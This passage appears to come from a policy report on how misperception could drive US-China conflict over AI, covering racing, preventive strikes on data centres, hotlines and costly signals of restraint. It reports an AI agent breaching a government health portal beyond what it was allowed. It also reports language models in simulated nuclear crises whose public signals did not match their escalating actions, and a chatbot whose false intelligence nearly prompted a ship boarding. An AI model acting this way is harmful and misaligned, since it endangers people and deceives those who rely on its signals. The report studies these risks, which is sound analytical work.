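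Beijing can also benefit from voicing suspicion of American companies in public. In 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) suggests that whether the charge was true mattered less than the signal it sent, which put pressure on Washington in trade talks and encouraged buyers to choose Chinese chips. An American who took the accusation at face value might therefore overestimate how frightened Beijing was.

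### Cutting safety work to keep up

A developer that fears losing a race has a reason to skip work that slows it down. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely. A race would therefore leave less time and money for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It would also make both countries more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety research.

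In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" over AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Suppose an official thinks that rushing a system into use adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. Rushing makes sense only if it also cuts the risk of an equally terrible Chinese victory by at least 10 points. If China is not racing for superintelligence, rushing adds risk with almost no benefit.

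Fear of China already features in American arguments against safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the general argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and replies that AI advances spread too quickly for deregulation to produce a lasting lead, and that well-designed rules often help innovation.

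These examples show that fear of China is a popular argument against regulation, but they do not show how much safety work it has prevented. Companies would probably have opposed costly rules anyway, and competition with other American laboratories also gives them a reason to hurry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a large lead could use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. Even if both assumptions hold, a three-month lead would give the United States at most three months for extra safety work before Chinese laboratories caught up.

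### Attacking a feared leader

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might consider a preventive attack. Patell and Guest note that it could first doubt whether AI can provide such an advantage, whether the rival is on course to get it, and whether the rival would use it to threaten the government's survival.

Suppose China's leaders put each of these at 50%, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that American AI will destroy their state is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%. Suppose also that an attack on American data centres would halve this danger, but might start a nuclear war that destroyed China anyway. If *D* is the danger from waiting and *w* is the chance of such a war, attacking leaves China safer only if:

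*w* + (1 − *w*) × *D*/2 < *D*

| What China's leaders believe | Danger from waiting | Attack is safer only if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for each | 13% | 7% |
| 90% for each | 73% | 57% |
| 90% for the first two, 10% that the US would use its advantage this way | 8% | 4% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out all the other downsides of an attack. But it shows why intentions matter even to Chinese leaders who are nearly certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. If they think Washington is very unlikely to use that advantage to destroy them, an attack makes little sense. An American president who feared a Chinese lead would face the same calculation.

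Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They describe a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

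Such deterrence depends on governments recognising a bid for dominance. A nervous government might sabotage an ordinary commercial project, and a complacent one might act too late. In January 2025 Wang, who was then running the military contractor Scale AI, took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". A Chinese reader might therefore suspect that the proposal was meant to justify attacks on Chinese data centres.

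Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, consider preventive war much less likely. Patell and Guest place Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of expert opinion on its likelihood and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Citing a 2025 RAND paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, Rendall and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

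Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether a cyberattack could stop a large AI programme. Fearon has argued that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies might also copy a breakthrough before its owner could exploit it. The Lowy Institute commentary similarly notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

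If these sceptics are right, the most dangerous misperception may be the belief that AI will give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage. Two governments could understand each other's aims well and still come close to war because both overestimated that advantage.

An open attack on data centres seems very unlikely today, because few leaders appear to hold the extreme beliefs that would justify risking nuclear war. Covert sabotage is more plausible, since it costs less and a government can deny it. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

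In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up AGI could instead make relations between the powers more stable. One possible reason is that advanced AI might be less prone than people to the errors of judgement that lead to wars. But leaders would first have to get through the race without that help, and then trust it once they had it.

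### Disputes that better understanding would not settle

Some of the hostile readings are correct. The United States does want to stay ahead of China in AI, and China does want to stop depending on American technology. Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other country set the global standard. Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules and reviews that the United States had defined alone. Bessent and Cai seem to understand each other's positions well enough, but they disagree about who should make the rules.

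A contributor to the online discussion *China won't win the AI race* points out that people who don't believe in superintelligence may still see good reason to compete if they expect AI to bring gradual economic, military and industrial advantages. Real conflicts of interest can also grow. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that as Washington adds controls, a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

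One way to separate misperception from real conflict is to ask which policies each government would keep if it knew the other's plans. Washington would probably keep some chip controls even if it were sure China wanted AI mainly for economic growth, because the Chinese military could use the same chips. Beijing would probably keep building its own chip industry even if it were sure the November rule began with a scandal at Nvidia, because another scandal could lead to another rule. But each government would have much less reason to rush past safety tests or sabotage a laboratory if it knew the other was not seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

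Better information could also make Washington more worried. If China's government did begin an all-out push for superintelligence, it might do so without revising the AI+ Initiative or telling foreign visitors. The first signs might be companies losing access to their chips, or well-known engineers moving to jobs they could not discuss. Americans who knew those engineers would be more likely to notice.

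## How could a misreading involving AI start a military crisis?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

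*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. According to a long passage from the article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not reply to its questions.

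### Where someone could have stopped the error

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, its cargo list, into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

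| Step | What happened | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot | It misidentified the cargo | Comparing its answer with the manifest and the intercepts |
| Writing the report | AI put the answer into the usual format | A note saying that the conclusion came from a chatbot |
| Sending it out | The report circulated across the military | A second analyst working from the original intelligence |
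| Planning the operation | Commanders treated the report as reliable | A request for the evidence before any aircraft took off |
| Final preparations | Officials examined the report and called off the operation | This check worked |

The formatting may have done as much damage as the original mistake. While the answer was still in a chat window, the analyst knew a machine had written it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. Officers who read such reports normally assume someone has already weighed the sources.

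Nobody has explained why the analyst missed the error. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Such reliance would be a serious weakness in an analyst, whose job is largely to question information.

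An adversary could also cause such errors on purpose. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use the technology to make public information less useful to foreign spies. A chatbot that searches public sources might then repeat a planted story, and the reader would have no way to tell where the story came from.

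The last check worked, and luck may not be the only reason. Officials have more reason to ask for evidence before boarding a Chinese ship than before filing a routine report, so a dangerous error may be easier to catch than a trivial one. But CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They also said the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets.

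Three senior Democratic senators have asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened, so the public evidence is still only CNN's four sources. Because those sources agree on the outline, American forces probably did prepare to board the ship, but the claim about how close this came to war is one person's opinion.

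The false report was also easy to believe. Faucon and Seligman's *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (2025) reported that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods with military uses on their way from China to Iran. In April 2026 American forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and President Trump said it contained "a gift from China". Beijing denied this, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026). An officer who remembered these cases would have found a third suspicious cargo plausible. Asking Beijing would have achieved little, since China would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, and the question might have warned the crew.

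American intelligence made a very similar mistake in July 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. The ship waited at sea for weeks until Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and Chinese officials have resented the episode ever since. The danger of a false report about a Chinese ship therefore predates AI, but in 1993 the two governments argued for more than a month before anyone opened a container. In 2026, planes were in the air before anyone had properly examined the report.

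If the boarding had gone ahead, China's leaders could have found out from the ship's owner what was on board. They might have concluded that Washington had made up the claim about nuclear parts as a pretext for interfering with Chinese trade. The true explanation, that a chatbot had made a mistake and nobody had checked it, would have sounded like a poor excuse.

### Accidents that look deliberate

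On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong. The databases that should have warned planners about the embassy still had its old address. President Clinton apologised, but President Jiang Zemin would not take his call for a week, and many people in China still believe the attack was deliberate. They found it hard to accept that the world's best-equipped armed forces had relied on an out-of-date address. That reaction fits Jervis's finding that governments see too much coordination in what others do.

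AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can cause accidents that no one intended or even noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

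Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese government health database instead, Chinese investigators might have traced it to a company with a Pentagon contract. Chinese military researchers already tend to treat such companies as extensions of the American state. If the explanation had taken as long as it did in Australia, the investigators would have had about three months to draw their own conclusions.

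How much an intrusion reveals about intentions depends on how common accidents are. Suppose that Chinese investigators detect ten break-ins by American spies each year and one by a stray AI agent. The chance that a new break-in is deliberate is then:

10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

If stray agents caused 30 break-ins a year, the chance would fall to 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Investigators who knew this would be right to react more calmly. But the companies that run the agents usually learn about these accidents first, and if they keep quiet, the investigators will go on assuming 91%. Disclosing accidents publicly, even when it's embarrassing, therefore helps foreign governments judge the next break-in.

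Disclosing accidental break-ins by AI agents has a drawback, because once everyone knows they are common, a spy agency can pass off its own break-ins as accidents. The Egyptian army similarly disguised its preparations for war as an exercise in 1973. A government that has learned to dismiss break-ins as the work of stray AI agents may overlook preparations for a real attack.

A quick warning from the other side would help, and the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is meant to carry such warnings. But Washington cannot warn of an accident that a company has not reported to it.

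Even after an accident becomes public, people may disagree about its cause. The senators' letter pairs the ship incident with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and cites press reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame people instead. If Americans cannot agree whether a machine was at fault, a foreign government has little reason to accept the more innocent explanation.

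### Less time to ask

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, and investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's judgement depended on an idea of how Americans would start a war, which he could not have got from satellite data.

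AI can shorten the time available for this kind of judgement. Maven, the AI platform at the centre of American military operations, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them, according to Katrina Manson's reporting, summarised by GZERO Media (2026). If 100 officers working eight-hour shifts had to check every target, their time per target would fall from 48 minutes to under 10. The US military says that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson finds that their ability to cross-check is eroding.

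If a machine finishes in five minutes what used to take three hours, a commander could in principle spend the time saved considering what the other side meant. Maven's figures suggest that armed forces may instead use it to process more targets. They also fear being slower than an enemy. American officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind on AI in case it has to fight China. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a promise, made in a memo, to give leading AI models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff.

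The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China's warning satellites can detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert commanders within three or four minutes. This gives China's leaders more time to think before a missile lands, but it also lets them consider firing back before it does. For decades, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, so a false alarm would have passed without consequences when no missile landed. If China launched on warning instead, a false alarm could lead it to fire nuclear missiles at a country that hadn't attacked it.

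### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models do when they have to judge an opponent's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while attacking. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

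At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or offered even a small concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. The simulation included accidents that could make a move more severe than the player intended, and these turned GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into all-out war. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

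Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further once the crisis became serious. An opponent that had learned to trust its signals would have been unprepared. Yoder describes the same problem with rising states, whose good behaviour in easy times is poor evidence of what they will do later. Payne also found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible, contrary to the expectation that believable signals keep the peace.

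GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and won none of them, but when games had a fixed final turn, it escalated sharply as the end approached and won 75%. An army that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have expected it to be cautious under a deadline too.

These results need some caution because twenty-one games is a small sample, AI companies have since released much stronger models, and a game that declares a winner rewards gambles a real president might refuse. Payne also had no human players for comparison. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said it would let a chatbot decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A more likely danger is that a tired officer asks a model what the other side intends and accepts the answer, much as the analyst did with the ship.

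Two studies from 2024 found early signs of the same tendencies. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, sometimes in ways that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario. The comparison suggests that the models had learned much of how experts think about crises, but not their restraint.

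### Hotlines that nobody answers

If an accident or a false report starts a crisis, officers on both sides may need to talk within minutes. The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief Asia adviser, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

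On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, but even he struggled at first to reach anyone with authority. Each government blamed the other's pilot. They settled the matter with a letter in which the United States twice said it was "very sorry" but did not quite accept blame.

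Chinese officials may stay silent in such cases because they aren't ready to answer, not because they are hostile. Leaders in Beijing have to hear from their own forces, whose account may be self-serving, and then agree on a position. An official who answers the phone before then could say the wrong thing and suffer for it. But an American waiting for an answer can't tell whether the other side is confused or preparing to act.

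China also uses silence as a signal. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. In June 2023 its defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, in Singapore, and Chinese officials cited American sanctions on Li. Li argued there that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China. On this view, a reliable hotline mainly makes American patrols safer, so China loses little by leaving it unanswered, although doing so also deprives China of a way to explain an accident.

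China had an incident to explain in early 2023, when a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. American officials publicly treated it as a deliberate intrusion, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to China's defence minister, but China refused. The Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. General Milley thought high winds had blown it off its intended course, and President Biden said Xi had not known where it was.

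If Biden was right, even a president who answered the phone that week could not have fully explained what happened. The person who knows may be a technician at a launch site rather than whoever answers the hotline. An AI accident would pose the same problem, because the only people able to explain it might be engineers at a private company.

In roughly the two years to autumn 2023, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft, more than in the previous decade. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November to resume military talks, and on 21 December General Charles Brown, Milley's successor, spoke to General Liu Zhenli, the head of China's joint staff. The Pentagon later reported fewer risky intercepts. The talks may not have caused the drop, because a Chinese leadership that wanted calmer relations could have ordered both changes. None of the intercepts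 that happened while talks were suspended started a war.

On 31 October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia. Hegseth said they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. But in January 2026 China announced that it was investigating Liu Zhenli and its most senior general, Zhang Youxia. When Milley called General Li in 2020, it seems to have helped that the two had long known each other, and the American military has now lost the Chinese officers it had begun to know. An American caller could still get through, but would know less about who was speaking and whether that person still had the leadership's confidence.

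### Keeping people in control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the United States and China agreed in 2026 to keep humans in control of military decisions more generally.

Neither leader had an obvious reason to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, so the pledge was easy to make and reveals little about either government's intentions. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance, and a leader who always approved an AI's recommendation within four minutes would technically be keeping the pledge.

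A pledge about all military decisions would restrict far more, and its meaning would depend on the wording. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval, because a person would react too slowly. Both governments would presumably want to keep these guns. They would then have to agree whether a person must approve each drone strike, only the mission, or only the rules the drones follow. They have been reluctant to accept such commitments in agreements with many countries. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present supported a declaration on military AI, but both governments declined to sign it.

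People were in control throughout the ship incident. A person asked the chatbot, a person sent out the report, and commanders decided to prepare a boarding party. If armed Americans had boarded the Chinese ship, the United States would still have kept a promise of human control. Officials stopped the operation by going back to the intelligence behind the report. A more useful rule might require someone to check the underlying intelligence, without help from the system that wrote the report, before any use of force against the other country's ships or aircraft. Beijing could not verify that Washington was following such a rule, but Washington would have good reason to follow it anyway.

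## What would make a promise of restraint in AI believable?

The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons required Washington and Beijing to give up almost nothing, so neither learned much from it. A promise not to use advanced AI to destroy or dominate a rival would matter far more, and the rival would have more reason to doubt it. The usual remedy is a costly signal, an action that a state would be unlikely to take if it planned to break its promise.

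### Four ways to pay for a promise

James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A government ties its hands when it ensures that it will suffer if it breaks its word, for instance by making a promise in front of voters who would resent the breach. It sinks costs when it spends money that it can't recover, whatever it does next.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. These differences allow for two more kinds of signal. Installment costs arise in the future however the sender behaves. With reducible costs, the sender incurs the cost at once but recovers some of it by doing what it said it would.

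Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study for CSET.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later behaviour change the price? | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a broken promise costs anything | A public threat or promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Building facilities to test AI |
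| Installment | Later | No | Guarding and running that base | Continuing verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers some of it | Bomb shelters, which make a threatened war less costly to fight | Models whose inner workings people can follow |

A developer that makes its models easier to interpret spends research time and may have to accept weaker performance. It recovers some of this loss if it runs the models openly, because interpretable models are easier to repair and customers can check them. A developer with something to hide would recover less.

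Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

These were threats, though, and a promise of restraint might work differently. The participants also knew the exact price, which an intelligence analyst would have to guess. In an earlier experiment by Quek, more determined players were more likely to pay for a signal, but their opponents were just as likely to back down without one.

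### Signals that cost more than intended

The first of CSET's three case studies looks at what the major powers signal about military AI and autonomous weapons. A published policy can bind a government only if someone would notice a breach, and outsiders can't easily see the software inside a drone.

The second is about "democratic AI", the American commitment to build human rights and privacy into the technology. CSET thinks this commitment sends a powerful message about American values, but it could also alienate partners who don't share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

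The third concerns companies that release large language models. Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similar product, and the study described this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a careless rush. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. She had meant to analyse signals between states and companies, but Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, reportedly took the study as hostile and complained that it criticised his company and praised its rival.

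### A promise to outlast a change in power

Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of cost to the hardest case, in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten a rival's survival even then. They see two main obstacles to a believable promise. One is the type shift, in which a state's leaders or their aims change. The other is the power shift, in which the state becomes far stronger after making the promise. A penalty that looks ruinous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

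Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint under these conditions. To use made-up numbers, suppose the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government expects to gain 50 from dominating its rivals. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 80, because the war would also deprive it of the 50. It can therefore match anything the restrained government is willing to spend, so rivals can't tell the two apart by their spending.

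Installment costs fail for the same reason. This is a problem for CSET's list, because testing facilities and chip accounting fall under these two headings. Both measures may still be useful, because an inspector who counts chips learns something about the programme even if the counting costs little.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise can work better. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government gains nothing by attacking. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival still couldn't tell which kind it faced, but it wouldn't need to, because neither would gain by attacking.

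It is hard to say who would penalize a country for breaking a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Foreign governments usually retaliate by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a country that no longer needed their cooperation.

Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in reducible costs, such as an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. An aggressive United States might try to capture them first, but it would then have to strike two countries at once. A bigger problem is that the stake might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains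 from dominance. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee would go further by making an attack on a rival impossible or very difficult. A state could build AI systems that cannot do what an attack would require, such as design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. It could also build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, even on a president's orders.

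A rival that believed in such a guarantee could stop worrying about American intentions, because even a hostile president could not act on them. But engineers don't yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. Anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply undo much of its safety training, so the rival would need proof that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. It would also need to know that no secret model existed. And the guarantee would have to cover the model's successors, because AI systems increasingly help build the next generation.

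Weapons could also have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which would fire only after an enemy had attacked. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack, and each side would have a motive to fool it. A missile that switches itself off when it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, since it only has to detect its own location. But the United States would have to fit such limits to much of its arsenal and convince others that it wasn't building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

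In the near term, Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. They think each step would probably be too weak alone, but that several together might reassure a rival. Some could also backfire. Beijing might take new rules for secret weapons programmes that use AI as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

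Diplomacy is also a weak signal in their view, but unlike the other measures, regular talks could show American officials whether the other side believed their promises and whether it was considering an attack. Repeated contact also gives fresh evidence about aims that may be changing. A promise that convinced Beijing in 2026 might need renewing after the next American election.

### How much reassurance is enough?

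The simplest model in Patell and Guest's appendices covers the type shift. A rival sees a sincere promise of restraint but thinks there is a probability *p* that the United States will turn aggressive once it has a decisive advantage. The rival would lose *V* if it were destroyed and *c* if it fought a preventive war. Waiting has an expected loss of *pV*, so the rival holds off only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*. If it would lose 100 from destruction and 20 from war, it will tolerate up to a 20% chance that the United States turns aggressive.

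This version of the model treats the American advantage as certain. Patell and Guest argue that restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals doubt that the advantage will come, or that it is possible at all. Adding that doubt shows how much it could help.

| Chance that the US gains a decisive advantage | Highest chance of later American aggression that the rival will tolerate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
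| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

If the rival puts the chance of an American advantage at one in four, a fairly weak promise is enough. The rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to last until the rival caught up. This is a good argument for making promises early, because the same promise will reassure less if AI keeps improving and dominance starts to look likely.

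The model assumes that a preventive war would certainly remove the danger, and its result depends heavily on what that war would cost. A nuclear war might cost China almost as much as the destruction it feared, so *c*/*V* would be close to 1 and China would have little reason to attack even if it thought American promises worthless. Peace would then depend mostly on fear of retaliation rather than on promises. Sabotage costs less. If a cyberattack cost only 2 and was sure to work, China would tolerate no more than a 2% chance of later aggression. Preventing sabotage would therefore take much stronger promises than preventing open war.

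### When a company slows down

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of learning from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects including alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in the laws it was proposing.

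The delay looks like a significant sacrifice. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

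Other evidence suggests that the six-week delay was a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have liked something else in the essay, but they evidently didn't think the delay would do the company much harm. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. Six weeks is a small concession by comparison.

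Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. The law Amodei proposes would require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

Anthropic's motives are open to dispute as well. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead benefits from a rule that slows everyone, because it stays ahead. But it loses some of that lead if it slows down alone, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than the September essay was.

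An outsider also has to know that the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake delay. Amodei's answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its commitments.

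*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% for research on more capable models and 19% to serve customers. A real slowdown would lower the research share. Beijing might not trust an American auditor, but a series of such figures would be harder to fake than one announcement.

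### Whose promise is it?

Even a genuine delay at Anthropic would be weak evidence of what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. The company can't bind the Pentagon or OpenAI. It delayed the training partly to protect its models from theft, and Amodei wants to keep export controls on China. In the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that Anthropic is worried about safety and also wants America to stay ahead.

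An analyst who sees American companies as extensions of the state might mistake the delay for a change in national policy. When OpenAI carried on training, the same analyst might decide that the delay had been a trick. Someone who knew people at both companies would be less likely to make either mistake, because they would know that the two companies compete and often disagree.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Six weeks without a training run could matter a great deal to investors but hardly at all to a general. The summary adds that public and private signals can be powerful together. If Washington required every American developer to wait, and let outsiders check, Beijing would learn much more than it can from one company's choice. Lifland goes further and favors pausing AI research and development as soon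 as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", before trying to negotiate a joint slowdown.

### Chip controls on the eve of a summit

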